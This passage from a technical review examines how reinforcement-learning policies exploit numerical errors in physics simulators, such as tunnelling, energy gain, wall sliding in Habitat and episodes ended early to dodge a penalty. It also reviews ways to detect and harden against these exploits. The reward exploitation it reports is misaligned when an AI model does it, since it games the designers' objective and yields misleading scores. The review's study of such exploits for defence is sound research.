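Even with identical settings, one engine may be less accurate than another. In 2015 Erez and colleagues measured the largest timestep at which a simulated hand kept hold of an object: 16 milliseconds in MuJoCo, 2 in PhysX, 1/4 in ODE and 1/32 in Bullet. At small enough timesteps, all four engines agreed that the hand should hold the object. A policy transferred from MuJoCo to ODE at 2 milliseconds might therefore drop the object because of an error in ODE. Engineers should reduce the timestep in both simulators before comparing them, and may have to tune each one separately, as Coppelia Robotics' *Physics engine differences* advises.

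### Testing the physics engine itself

Designers can also search for faults before any policy finds them. Wrong answers are hard to recognise, though, because nobody knows exactly where a tumbling object should end up. In *PHYFU*, Xiao, Liu and Wang (2023) considered comparing engines with each other but rejected the idea, because engines use different material models and integrators, so their results differ for legitimate reasons.

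They used *fuzzing* instead, which means running a program on many generated inputs. Their test relies on the fact that, in a deterministic, non-chaotic system without friction, two different starting states cannot reach the same final state under the same forces. The program takes a valid starting state, changes it slightly and simulates both versions. It then uses the simulator's derivatives to adjust the changed starting state, trying to make the two final states match. If the final states match while the starting states still differ, the simulated motion is wrong. If the final states never match, the derivatives are probably wrong.

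Xiao and colleagues tested Brax, Warp, Taichi and Nimble on two scenes each, with 10,000 inputs per scene. Of these inputs, 5,932 (7.4%) broke the rule, and 341 of those were possible false alarms. Many of the others involved wrong derivatives, which can send a derivative-based search in the wrong direction but do not affect the simulated motion.

Nimble had a bug that would have been very useful to a policy: it applied each impulse twice when several objects collided at the same moment. A body moving at 1 metre per second that should have stopped would instead have rebounded at the same speed. Brax considered contact only at the end of each timestep, and a user had independently blamed this fault for poor training results.

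The rule excludes friction, so this test cannot cover a walking robot's footsteps. *Metamorphic testing* is more flexible. It checks whether the output changes as expected when the input changes in a known way, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output. *Applying metamorphic testing to a 2D physics engine*, by Takemura and Tsuchiya, presents a framework that runs these checks automatically.

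Rotating or moving a whole scene could reveal several of the artifacts described earlier. If an engineer rotates the scene by 45 degrees, the motion should rotate with it, but a friction pyramid fixed to the floor would change the grip. Moving the scene 10,000 metres away should change only the positions, so any other change would point to rounding. With a trained policy, the engineer could compare returns before and after the change, as long as the policy does not observe its absolute heading or position.

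These rules don't show whether the simulation resembles reality. *Testing Physics Engines with Live Robot Programming* (Fabry and Sinclair, 2016) proposes checking this with small tests, based on real situations, that engineers can run on different engines.

### Using learning agents to find faults

Game developers use reinforcement learning's tendency to find exploits as a way to test games. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021) removed the collision surface from one wall of a test level and rewarded agents for moving towards a series of goals. A scripted agent followed its map of permitted routes and never went through the wall. The learning agents spread out over the level early in training and later took the shortcut through the wall.

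In another level, the researchers placed five areas where a player would get stuck. They found all five by marking where agents ran out of time. These results are clear, but the researchers knew where to look because they had planted the faults. Training also took between 50 million and 1 billion frames, depending on the level.

*Automated Video Game Testing Using Synthetic and Human-Like Agents* (2019) reports that its agents were competitive with human testers on three small games with 45 bugs across 12 levels. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues trained a population of agents to score against the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of the ice hockey game *NHL 26*. A single experiment found six scoring exploits similar to those human testers had found in sessions lasting hours. The exploits relied on weaknesses in the goalie's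 behaviour, so they show that the search works on a commercial game but not that it finds physics errors.

Fuchs and colleagues trained a population of agents because ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on a single solution, so an agent that has found one exploit is unlikely to look for another. Other projects reward exploration instead. The agents in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) try to cover as much of the game as possible, whatever the score. *CCPT* (2022) combines curiosity with imitation of human play so that agents explore near the routes a player would take. It also highlights paths that reveal missing collision boxes or glitches.

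A robotics team could adapt this by rewarding an agent for unexplained energy or deep penetration instead of the task. The curiosity-driven humanoid that learned to fly in PyBullet suggests that an agent can find simulator faults even by accident. The team would still need to check whether a policy trained on the real task could reach the same faults and gain reward from them. A policy that loses reward for falling may never use a fault that requires the robot to throw itself at its own legs.

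## How can an environment be hardened?

A designer who finds an exploit can compute the physics more accurately, limit how much the agent can gain from the numerical error, change the reward or the learning algorithm, or randomise the simulation so that exploiting the error no longer works reliably.

| Defence | What it stops | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate computation | Errors that shrink with refinement | Computing time | The designer refines the wrong setting |
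| Limits | Large, sudden gains from any cause | Very little computing time | Useful motion suffers, or small gains add up |
| Changes to reward or learning | Exploits with a measurable sign, such as overlap | Tuning and engineering time | The policy avoids the penalty by giving up the task |
| Randomisation | Exploits that need precise conditions | Much more training | Every version shares the same error |

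### More accurate computation

A smaller physics timestep lengthens only the part of training spent on physics. If physics takes a share p of the training time, running k times as many physics updates multiplies the total by 1 + (k − 1)p. When physics takes 5% of the time, roughly its share in the MuJoCo Playground breakdown that Abuelsamen cites, quartering the timestep adds only 15% to training time. When physics takes 80%, the same change makes training 3.4 times as long.

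Recent projects still use coarse settings. *MoDex* (2026), which trains a robot hand to grasp several objects, uses a timestep of 1/60 of a second in PhysX, split into two substeps. The solver runs eight iterations for positions and none for velocities.

The control step should stay the same when the timestep changes. *ModelicaGym* (2019) compares five timesteps on a balancing task and recommends 0.1 seconds, because training was too slow with very small timesteps and the agent never got beyond four steps at 0.5 seconds. But the agent seems to have acted once per timestep, so a longer timestep also gave it fewer chances to correct itself. Some rewards also need attention, since Fu and colleagues found that the benefit of their smoothness reward did not transfer to another simulator even after rescaling.

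Reducing the timestep can stop tunnelling, but it takes a lot of computation. To catch a very small body moving at 10 metres per second before it passes the middle of a wall, the simulator needs a timestep below 2.5 milliseconds if the wall is 5 centimetres thick, and below 0.5 milliseconds if it is 1 centimetre thick. *Continuous collision detection* instead calculates where a body's path between two collision checks first meets an obstacle. The designer can usually switch it on for fast bodies only. Some engines consider only straight-line motion, so a rapidly turning limb may still pass through an obstacle. The method also does not prevent overlap caused by soft contacts or by a solver that stops before converging.

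Extra solver iterations help most when masses are very unequal, but the number needed grows quickly with the mass ratio. At high ratios, a solver that handles all contacts together may take less computing time. However, Bao and colleagues note that the choice of solver also affects whether repeated runs give identical results and how well the simulator runs on parallel hardware.

Storing each robot's position relative to a nearby origin keeps the numbers small, which removes most of the rounding error with almost no extra computation. This is often faster than switching to double precision, because many graphics processors do 64-bit arithmetic tens of times more slowly than 32-bit arithmetic.

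More accurate computation doesn't help if it addresses the wrong error. In PhysX, for example, extra solver iterations made cans fly out of a basket even faster. A lower average error may not be enough either. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes neural networks trained on 6 million recorded transitions to imitate a MuJoCo model of a four-legged robot. One network predicted the MuJoCo physics more accurately than an earlier, published network at 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead. An existing policy could walk in the earlier network but not in the more accurate one, where it fell in 15.5% of episodes and earned 31% of the tracking reward it earned in MuJoCo. Presumably the remaining errors mattered more in the states the policy visited.

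### Limits on speed, force and correction

A limit can weaken an exploit even if the designer doesn't know its cause. For example, an engine can cap the speed at which it separates overlapping bodies. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so lowering the cap from 0.5 to 0.1 metres per second cuts the maximum energy one correction can add from 0.125 to 0.005 joules per kilogram.

Torque limits work in a similar way. Under explicit Euler, the spurious energy from a constant force is proportional to the force squared, so halving the limit cuts that energy to a quarter. Speed limits also make overlaps shallower. *MoDex* caps the hand's joints at 6.28 radians per second. At that speed, the tip of a finger assumed to be 10 centimetres long moves about 5 millimetres per substep, so it cannot get much deeper than that into an object before the next collision test.

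Designers can also limit the policy's commands. *No Eyes, No Problem* (2026) describes a robot hand that learns to rotate two balls in its palm without seeing them. Each joint's target could change only by a limited amount per step, so large outputs did not cause equally large jumps. The policy learned smoother motion, which the real hand could follow more easily.

A limit that is too strict interferes with the task, as Zhou and colleagues' permanent cap on PhysX's separation speed probably did. A looser limit still lets a body gain some energy from the numerical error. A body thrown upwards at 0.1 metres per second lands after about 0.02 seconds, so it can hop about 50 times a second. If it gained 0.005 joules per kilogram on each hop, the error would supply 0.25 watts per kilogram.

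An environment should also end the episode if any number becomes infinite or NaN, and give that episode the lowest possible score. Otherwise, crashing the simulator can score better than failing at the task. For example, a robot that loses 1 point per decision until it reaches a goal would score −500 if it hadn't reached the goal after 500 decisions, but −100 if it crashed the simulator after 100.

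With discounting, the designer can calculate how large a crash penalty must be. If no reward is below −1 and γ is 0.99, the return from continuing cannot be below −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100, so a penalty larger than 100 makes crashing worse than continuing. The program must test for NaN explicitly, before any other code replaces the NaN with an ordinary number.

### Penalties that change what the policy learns

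Many rewards include penalties that discourage violent motion. *DeXtreme* (2022) trains a robot hand to turn a cube, with a main reward of 1/(d + 0.1), where d is the remaining rotation, so the reward reaches 10 when the cube is aligned. It also subtracts 0.003 times the sum of the squared joint speeds, so one joint moving at 10 radians per second lowers the reward by 0.3 per step. Such a penalty discourages needless speed, but it wouldn't stop a policy from moving that fast if the resulting exploit added 1 point per step.

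If the penalty for unreliable predictions is too large, the policy may learn to avoid the task. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* describes a policy trained inside the network that learned from 6 million transitions. The network made several predictions of each next state, and the policy lost reward when they disagreed, since disagreement suggests an unreliable prediction. The penalty outweighed any reward for walking, so the policy learned to end episodes early, and over 2,000 updates their length fell from 228 steps to 1.

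If each step earns a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1.5, an episode of 228 steps scores −114 and an episode of one step scores −0.5. The errors in this case came from a learned model, but a penalty on overlap or contact force in a physics engine could fail in the same way.

### IndustReal's penalty for overlap

*IndustReal* tests a defence that changes how the algorithm learns from each episode. Its policies insert round and rectangular pegs into holes in Isaac Gym, with clearances of 0.5 to 0.6 millimetres. The method, called a simulation-aware policy update, measures overlap as follows:

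1. Sample 1,000 points on and inside the peg's mesh, and place them at the peg's current position relative to the part with the hole.
2. For each point that lies inside the solid material of that part, calculate the distance to the nearest surface.
3. Take the largest of these distances as the episode's penetration depth.

This check uses the meshes instead of the engine's list of contacts, so false contacts in that list would not affect it. It could still miss an overlap between the sampled points, or a brief one if it examines only one position per episode.

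The experiment compared four ways of using the depth d:

| Condition | Return used if d is below 1 mm | Return used if d is above 1 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Full return | Full return |
| Filter only | Full return | None |
| Weight only | Return × (1 − tanh(d/ε)) | Return × (1 − tanh(d/ε)) |
| Filter and weight | Return × (1 − tanh(d/ε)) | None |

The constant ε determines how quickly the weight falls. If ε were 1 millimetre, an episode with 0.2 millimetres of overlap would keep 80% of its return, and one with 0.5 millimetres would keep 54%.

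The researchers then tested the trained policies in simulation, using five random seeds with 1,000 trials each. They counted successes at several levels of strictness, from accepting every insertion to accepting only those with less than 0.5 millimetres of overlap. The policy trained with both the filter and the weight succeeded in 84.9% to 87.6% of trials, depending on the level. The other three conditions stayed at or below 40% at both the strictest and the most lenient levels.

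Under the lenient count, any insertions the baseline policy achieved by pushing pegs through solid material would have counted as successes. The baseline still rarely succeeded, so the result is clearer evidence that the method improved learning than that it removed an exploit. Perhaps episodes with deep overlap gave the baseline misleading feedback, which slowed its progress towards any solution.

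It is unclear why neither the filter nor the weight worked alone. The five seeds varied only the tests, so if each condition had a single training run, luck could explain part of the difference. Repeating the training several times would help check this.

The method requires returns that are never negative. Multiplying a return of −100 by 0.24 raises it to −24, which would reward overlap. The policy also learns nothing from episodes the filter discards, so training may hardly progress if nearly every early episode has deep overlap.

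### Jakobi's minimal simulations

Randomisation can make an artifact too unreliable to be worth exploiting. Jakobi (1997) proposed a systematic way to do this in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*. He distinguished a simulation's *base set aspects*, which model something the controller needs in reality, from its *implementation aspects*, which have no real counterpart and exist only because the program needs some value or rule.

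Jakobi recommended varying both the base set aspects and the implementation aspects of a simulation from trial to trial. Small changes to the base set aspects train controllers to tolerate inaccurate models. Changes to the implementation aspects should be large enough that a controller can succeed reliably only by ignoring those aspects.

He tested this on the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 centimetres across. The robot had to drive along a corridor, notice which side a lamp was on, and turn to that side at a T-junction. The simulation consisted of about 300 lines of code and two small tables. In place of a junction, it moved the robot from one straight corridor into the middle of another and turned it to face the wall.

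In a real maze, the robot would have the opening of the first corridor behind it, but the simulation had a continuous wall there. Jakobi therefore made the sensor readings from that part of the wall high in some trials, low in some and random in others. He also varied the corridor width between 13 and 23 centimetres and the robot's starting direction by up to 22.5 degrees either way. Controllers that succeeded reliably in this crude simulation also worked robustly on the real robot.

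The variation must occur between trials, because controllers can learn to use noise that is always present. *Noise and The Reality Gap*, by Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, describes earlier experiments in which some controllers evolved in simulations with more noise than the real robot had. They used the extra noise to score well in simulation, but failed badly on the robot.

By Jakobi's reasoning, the timestep and the contact solver are implementation aspects, so designers should vary them too. Like other noise, this variation may not remove an error that always has the same sign. For example, if an exploit's gain is proportional to the timestep, drawing the timestep uniformly at random from 2.5 to 7.5 milliseconds gives the same average gain as fixing it at 5. Jakobi's method requires that the variants share nothing a controller could use, but in this example they all add energy.

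An unreliable exploit can still raise a controller's average score. Scoring each controller by its worst trial would remove that advantage, but a single unlucky trial could then eliminate a good controller. Jakobi also warned that with too much variation, reliable controllers may fail to evolve at all.

### Has anyone randomised the timestep, solver or engine?

Domain randomisation usually leaves the numerical settings fixed. *HIGenNTO* (2026) describes a humanoid trained to interact with objects while friction, bounciness, mass and other physical properties vary, but the simulator always runs 200 physics updates per second. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) lists 95 randomised parameters, including the time between actions. This is the control step, not the physics timestep, and it was varied to imitate delays in the real controller.

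Randomising physical parameters can itself create numerical errors. Muratore and colleagues warn that low masses quickly make the equations stiff, which may require an implicit integrator. They also describe a stack of cubes whose sizes change at every step without a matching change in their positions. The cubes lose contact or overlap, which creates artificial movement. Most projects avoid this movement by randomising only at the start of each episode.

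In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a robot hand to turn a block while varying its physical parameters over wide ranges. They scaled the masses of the hand's links by factors of 0.5 to 1.5 and the joint damping by factors of 0.3 to 3. Combining the lowest mass with the highest damping raises the damping per unit of mass sixfold. With an explicit damper, that could raise hd from a safe 0.4 to an unstable 2.4. MuJoCo, the engine they used, avoids this particular problem by treating joint damping implicitly.

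Andrychowicz and colleagues also randomised the timestep, setting it to 8 milliseconds plus a random amount drawn from an exponential distribution. On the real robot hand, the fully randomised policy reached a median of 13 goals in a row, against 2 without physics randomisation and 0 without any randomisation, in 10 trials each. They did not test the timestep separately, so its contribution is unknown. Because the timestep never fell below 8 milliseconds, errors that grow with the timestep were always present.

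Full randomisation increased the simulated experience needed to reach the same simulated performance from about 3 years to about 100 years, and the computing time from 1.5 hours to 50 hours.

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes a later system that also varied the timestep and automatically adjusted the ranges of its parameters during training. No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of randomising either the timestep or the solver settings. A simple experiment would be to train some policies with a fixed timestep and others with a varying one, keeping the control step and the average number of updates the same, and then run a refinement test on all of them.

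There is more evidence about randomising the engine. Besides their three-engine mixture, Lei and colleagues tested policies from single engines and smaller mixtures in MuJoCo:

| Training engines | Success in MuJoCo |
|---|---|
| IsaacSim | 3.6% |
| IsaacSim and Genesis | 10.0% |
| Genesis | 12.1% |
| IsaacGym | 50.0% |
| All three | 56.4% |

The headline 52.8% improvement is the difference in percentage points between the full mixture and IsaacSim, the weakest single engine. IsaacGym alone came within 6.4 points of the mixture, and adding IsaacSim to Genesis gave a slightly worse result than Genesis alone. Choosing a suitable engine therefore mattered more in this test than adding engines.

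Training on the mixture was also slower, at 5.0 seconds per iteration with all three engines compared with 2.1 seconds with IsaacGym alone, mainly because the other engines had to wait for Genesis. Training in the engines one after another instead of together reduced success in MuJoCo to below that of single-engine training, apparently because the policy forgot what it had learned earlier.

### When one repair exposes the next error

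Lehman and colleagues recount how William Punch and a group of physicists used evolution to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search produced very low energies by putting all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed the model to prevent this, but the next search found another very low-energy arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration.

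The first flaw was probably a modelling error, since calculating the same forces more precisely would not have kept the atoms apart. When a numerical artifact that gave the best exploit is removed, an optimiser may likewise find the next best one.

After repairing a fault, the designer has to train again and test the new policy, because it may exploit another fault. Suppose a robot earns 100 by walking properly, and three separate faults would let it earn 160, 140 or 125. If the designer repairs only the largest fault, the robot can still earn 140. Testing the old policy in the repaired simulator won't reveal this, because that policy never used the second fault. It also helps to repair the cause as well as the visible behaviour, as Cheney's team did when they changed their timestep calculation.

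### When realism impedes learning

Some defences also make a simulation more realistic, which can make learning harder. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues, 2026) argues that realistic motor gains and torque limits interfere with exploration in large humanoids. Early in training, the policy tries random joint targets. A light robot responds with small, rapid movements that soon develop into steps. A heavy robot needs stiffer joint control to hold itself up, so a smaller random error is enough to push its motors to their limits.

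A scaling argument supports this. If every dimension of a robot grows by a factor c, the required stiffness grows as c⁴ but the available torque only as c³. Doubling the size therefore halves the distance from the target at which a motor reaches its limit, for example from 0.5 to 0.25 radians. If targets are random with a standard deviation of 0.3 radians, the share of targets beyond this distance rises from about 10% to 40%.

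Morgenstein and colleagues also describe "simulator lock-in". After a team has spent a lot of effort matching one simulator to its robot, trying another engine takes too much work, because the measured settings may not work there. They add that too much domain randomisation makes policies overly cautious, so teams have put more effort into measuring their robots.

One solution uses two simulators. The policy first learns to walk in a simplified one, which uses low gains and omits delays, joint friction and torque limits. At the same time, a neural network learns to predict the robot's next pose. A new policy then trains in a carefully validated simulator, where it earns reward for matching these predictions.

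Removing the torque limits could make exploits easier in the simplified simulator, but the validated simulator should then filter out motions that depend on those exploits. If the predicted poses are physically impossible, however, the new policy will still be rewarded for approaching them. Morgenstein and colleagues used the approach on one humanoid, Apptronik's Apollo. The scaling argument is plausible, but they did not report a numerical comparison with ordinary training, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

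### Training from coarse to fine

A designer can also save computing time by using accurate physics only later in training. In *Progressive-Resolution Policy Distillation*, Kadokawa, Tahara and Matsubara (2024) trained a robot arm to lift rocks out of soil with a bucket. They simulated the soil as small boxes. One simulation step took 0.24 milliseconds with 70-millimetre boxes and 5.03 milliseconds with 10-millimetre boxes.

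Training started with the largest boxes, and their size fell by 10 millimetres each time the policy reached a 95% success rate.

| Training method | Training time | Success on real rocks |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse to fine | About 90 minutes | 88.1% |
| Finest resolution throughout | About 600 minutes | 88.5% |

Each figure for real rocks comes from 540 attempts, so the two methods worked about equally well. Training at all resolutions at once took more than four times as long as going from coarse to fine. Coarse training was useful as a first stage but not enough by itself. Policies trained only with 70-millimetre boxes succeeded over 95% of the time at that resolution, but did much worse in the finest simulation and lifted only 64.3% of the real rocks.

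At each change of resolution, the algorithm keeps the new policy close to the old one only while the old policy's actions still appear better. An exploit that no longer works should therefore stop influencing the new policy, but it could still leave the policy where no small change leads to a good solution. Kadokawa and colleagues varied the size of the soil particles, so the method still needs testing with varied timesteps or numbers of solver iterations.

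### An order of work for a fixed budget

Suppose a designer has 100 hours of computing time. A training run with a 5-millisecond timestep takes 40 hours, half of it for physics. Using 1.25 milliseconds throughout would take 100 hours and leave nothing for a second run. Using it for only the last tenth of training would take 46 hours, so the designer could afford two runs and still have 8 hours for tests. A sensible order of work would be:

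1. Make the repairs that need almost no computing time. These include implicit damping, realistic torque limits, a cap on correction speed, origins close to each robot, and a NaN check that gives the lowest score. Check that the limits still allow the contacts the task needs.
2. Measure how much of the training time physics takes. If it is only a few percent, use a finer timestep from the start.
3. Otherwise, train with coarse physics and switch to fine physics near the end. Save the policy at the switch and compare its return in both versions, which provides a refinement test at little extra cost.
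4. If the return drops, change one setting at a time to find the cause. Repair that fault, or refine only the setting responsible.
5. Use the second run to train in the repaired environment, then repeat the tests on the new policy.
6. If an exploit remains, try an overlap penalty or randomised numerical settings. These come last because they need tuning and more training, and neither has clear evidence yet that it removes numerical exploits.

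## What do these exploits mean for transfer to real robots?

A policy that gains reward from a numerical artifact loses that gain on a real robot. The behaviour can fail on the robot or damage it. The inflated score can also lead researchers to pick the wrong policy or training method before they test anything on hardware.

Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, evolved gaits for a small four-legged robot in the Bullet physics engine and scored each one by the distance covered in ten seconds. Over ten runs, the best gaits covered an average of 1,294 millimetres in simulation but only 411 millimetres on the real robot. Mouret and colleagues mainly blame contact models that simulate slipping poorly, and unstable gaits that magnify small errors. They don't report a run with a smaller timestep, so the experiment can't separate numerical artifacts from modelling errors.

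The evidence that these exploits damage real robots is weaker. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) warns that a policy which relies on simulator flaws can endanger the robot and people near it. This is plausible because impact energy rises with the square of speed. If an overlap error rewards a robot for stamping at 4 metres per second instead of 1, the real robot has to absorb 16 times as much energy at each footfall. However, there seems to be no well-documented case of a robot breaking because of a numerical artifact.

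Misranking has the best evidence, which comes from a study of indoor navigation.

### Sliding along walls in Habitat

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2020) tested whether scores in the Habitat simulator predict how well a real robot finds its way. The robot, a small wheeled LoCoBot with a camera, had to reach a given point in a room it had never seen, using four actions: move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees left or right, and stop. An attempt succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal in at most 200 steps. The researchers limited each attempt to 40 collisions to protect the robot.

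The researchers placed cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room in three arrangements, scanned each one in 3D and loaded the scans into the Habitat simulator. Nine navigation models then attempted the same five routes three times in each arrangement, in simulation and in reality. Of the 810 runs, the 405 in the real room took 40.5 hours.

Besides the success rate, they used *success weighted by path length*, or SPL. A failed attempt scores 0, and a successful one scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken. If the shortest route is 6 metres and the robot drives 8, it scores 0.75.

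To compare simulation with reality, they calculated the *sim-to-real correlation coefficient*, which is the ordinary Pearson correlation across models. If model i scores sᵢ in simulation and rᵢ on the robot, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all models, then

SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²]

A value of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, so a better simulated score always goes with a better real one. A value near 0 means the simulated scores barely help predict the real ones.

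With the settings of a 2019 Habitat competition, the correlation between simulated and real performance was 0.603 for SPL (success weighted by path length) and only 0.18 for success. Nearly every model succeeded almost every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely. When the models were ranked by SPL, 9 of the 36 pairs changed order between simulation and reality.

One cause was that Habitat slid an agent along a wall when it hit at an angle, whereas the real robot's bump sensors made it stop. Habitat also measured each move as a straight line from start to finish. An agent that slid 15 centimetres along one side of a corner and 10 along the next would travel 25 centimetres, but Habitat would count 18. Agents learned to use this to take shortcuts that seemed to pass through walls.

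Kadian and colleagues then searched for the simulator settings with the highest correlation. They tried sliding on and off, each with 11 levels of *actuation noise*, which is random error in how far the simulated robot moves or turns. The best setting, with no sliding and no noise, raised the correlation to 0.875 for SPL and 0.844 for success, and reduced the number of reversed pairs to 5. The competition settings had no noise either, so the whole improvement came from switching off sliding. Adding noise didn't improve the correlation further, probably because the noise model didn't match the real robot well.

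The table gives the average SPL of each model. "Predicted depth" means that a neural network estimated distances from a colour image.

| Sensor | Sliding in training | Noise in training | Simulation, sliding on | Simulation, sliding off | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Off | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Depth | Off | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Depth | On | 0 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
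| Predicted depth | Off | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Predicted depth | Off | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Predicted depth | On | 0 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Colour | Off | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Colour | Off | 1.0 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Colour | On | 0 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

The predicted-depth model trained with sliding tied for second place in the original simulation but came sixth on the robot. The same model came first in all three tests, although it led second place by only 0.01 with sliding on.

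Kadian and colleagues write that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world", but their averages suggest a milder effect. The three models trained with sliding averaged 0.61 on the real robot, and the six trained without it averaged 0.55. A policy can therefore learn in a simulator with an exploitable flaw and still work fairly well on hardware, though these averages don't show that sliding helped, because training noise differed between the two groups.

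Sliding was a design choice. Truong, Chernova and Batra (2021), in *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents*, note that many simulators enable it by default, and Kadian and colleagues explain that it gives human players smooth control. A more exact calculation of the same rule would still let the agent slide, so sliding is a modelling error in the sense used here. The straight-line measurement is closer to a numerical artifact, because measuring the path at shorter intervals would remove the false shortcut. The study is therefore strong evidence that exploits can distort policy rankings, but weaker evidence about errors in integrators and contact solvers.

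The correlations are also uncertain because they come from only nine models. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about −0.10 to 0.91 for the original SPL correlation and 0.50 to 0.97 for the tuned one. Each model made only 45 real runs, so differences of a few hundredths in SPL could be due to chance. The researchers chose the best of 22 settings using the same nine models, which probably makes the tuned correlation look slightly better than it is. *Autonomous Embodied Agents* (2025) criticises the test room as very simple, with large boxes, an even floor and no doors.

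### How much of the gap is numerical?

Bao and colleagues divide the causes of the sim-to-real gap in two-legged walking into four groups: the robot's dynamics and motors, contact with the ground, sensing, and numerical solvers. They write that solver artifacts can distort or amplify errors from the other groups. Aljalbout and colleagues list 18 sources of mismatch, including numerical integration. Neither review estimates how much each source contributes to the gap.

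Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, trained running policies for Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. Their first policy ran more slowly on the real robot than in simulation because the simulated motors were more capable than the real ones. An electric motor's available torque falls as it speeds up, since the turning motor generates a voltage that opposes the supply. At half its unloaded top speed, a simple motor can produce only half its standstill torque.

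Miller and colleagues corrected the simulated motors in four steps:

1. They ran the first policy on the robot through four sequences of commands, five times each, and recorded joint positions, joint speeds and the policy's actions.
2. They ran the same commands in simulation and measured how far the distributions of these values differed from the recordings. This avoided comparing trajectories moment by moment, which soon drift apart.
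3. A search algorithm adjusted eight numbers, two for joint friction and six for the limits on torque and speed, to reduce the difference.
4. They trained a new policy with the fitted values and made minor changes to the reward weights.

The robot's top sustained speed rose from 3.7 to 5.2 metres per second. Miller and colleagues describe no change to the timestep or contact solver, so a better motor model seems to account for most of the gain. They had also measured the delay in sending commands to the motors and added a 5-millisecond delay to the simulation.

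Timing can matter even more in precise tasks. Wong and colleagues cite an assembly experiment by Kataoka and colleagues in which a real robot succeeded 50% of the time when the simulated motor commands included noise and interpolation, and never succeeded without them.

In two-armed manipulation, friction seems to be the main problem. Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Grounded Data Generation for Robust Bimanual Policy Learning*, used simulation to turn one human demonstration into thousands of successful examples, then trained policies to imitate them. The real robots rotated a large cardboard box or passed a bar between their hands, and most failures happened because an object slipped. Dai and colleagues attribute the slips mainly to friction and to cardboard giving way at its surface and edges. Their simulated box was rigid, so solving its equations more accurately would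 not remove this mismatch.

| Change to the simulator | Result on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Joint friction and motor limits fitted to Spot (Miller and colleagues) | Top speed rose from 3.7 to 5.2 m/s |
| Noise and interpolation added to motor commands (cited by Wong and colleagues) | Assembly success rose from 0% to 50% |
| Contact clusters increased from 2 to 4 (Vuong and Pham) | Pin insertion success rose from 0% to 100% |

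Of these, the contact clusters are the closest to a numerical setting, and they made as much difference as anything else in the table. But the tasks differ too much to rank the causes from the table. Motors, timing and friction probably cause most of the gap in ordinary locomotion and handling, while numerical choices may decide the outcome in tasks with many tight contacts.

Fitting simulation parameters to a real robot can also hide numerical errors. Suppose an implicit integrator removes some energy from each joint. A search that matches the simulation to the hardware would then choose less joint friction than the robot has, because the integrator supplies some of the damping. The fitted friction would match the robot's motion only with that integrator and timestep. A later refinement test could make the policy look worse simply because it reduces the integrator's damping and leaves the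 friction too low.

*Physical AI* (2026) advises engineers to identify the kind of gap between simulation and reality before changing anything, because each kind needs a different remedy. One kind it lists is a faulty success criterion, which counts an episode as a success in simulation although the same behaviour fails in reality. An example would be a simulated peg that cuts into its container.

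### Does a simulator need to be accurate or only predictive?

Kadian and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a simulator by whether it ranks policies correctly, even if it doesn't reproduce reality. A simulator that scores every policy 20 points too low would still identify the best one. With the tuned settings, Habitat took under a minute to do the comparison that had taken 40.5 hours on the robot.

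Several recent projects support this. *DREAM* (2026) reconstructed two real manipulation tasks in simulation and compared three policies. The simulated success rates were lower than the real ones, but their correlations with the real rates were 0.98 and 0.99, and the ranking was correct on both tasks. With only three policies, a random ranking would be correct one time in six. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) reports weaker agreement for five policies. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs ordered correctly minus the share ordered incorrectly, was 0.60, so the simulation ordered 8 of the 10 pairs correctly.

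*SimFoundry* (2026) also uses the *mean maximum rank violation*, because neither correlation nor the number of reversed pairs shows how much real performance would be lost by choosing the wrong policy. For each policy, this measure takes the largest difference in real score between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences over all policies. For the Habitat averages in the table, it falls from about 0.11 with sliding on to about 0.04 with sliding off.

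A predictive simulator can also reduce the number of real tests needed. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes SureSim, a method that combines many simulated runs with a few runs done both in simulation and on the robot. If the simulated and real outcomes of the same run have a correlation of ρ, even unlimited simulation can reduce the variance of the estimated real score by at most a fraction ρ². That is 81% at a correlation of 0.9, but only 4% at 0.2. In SureSim's low-correlation test, extra simulated runs added no precision.

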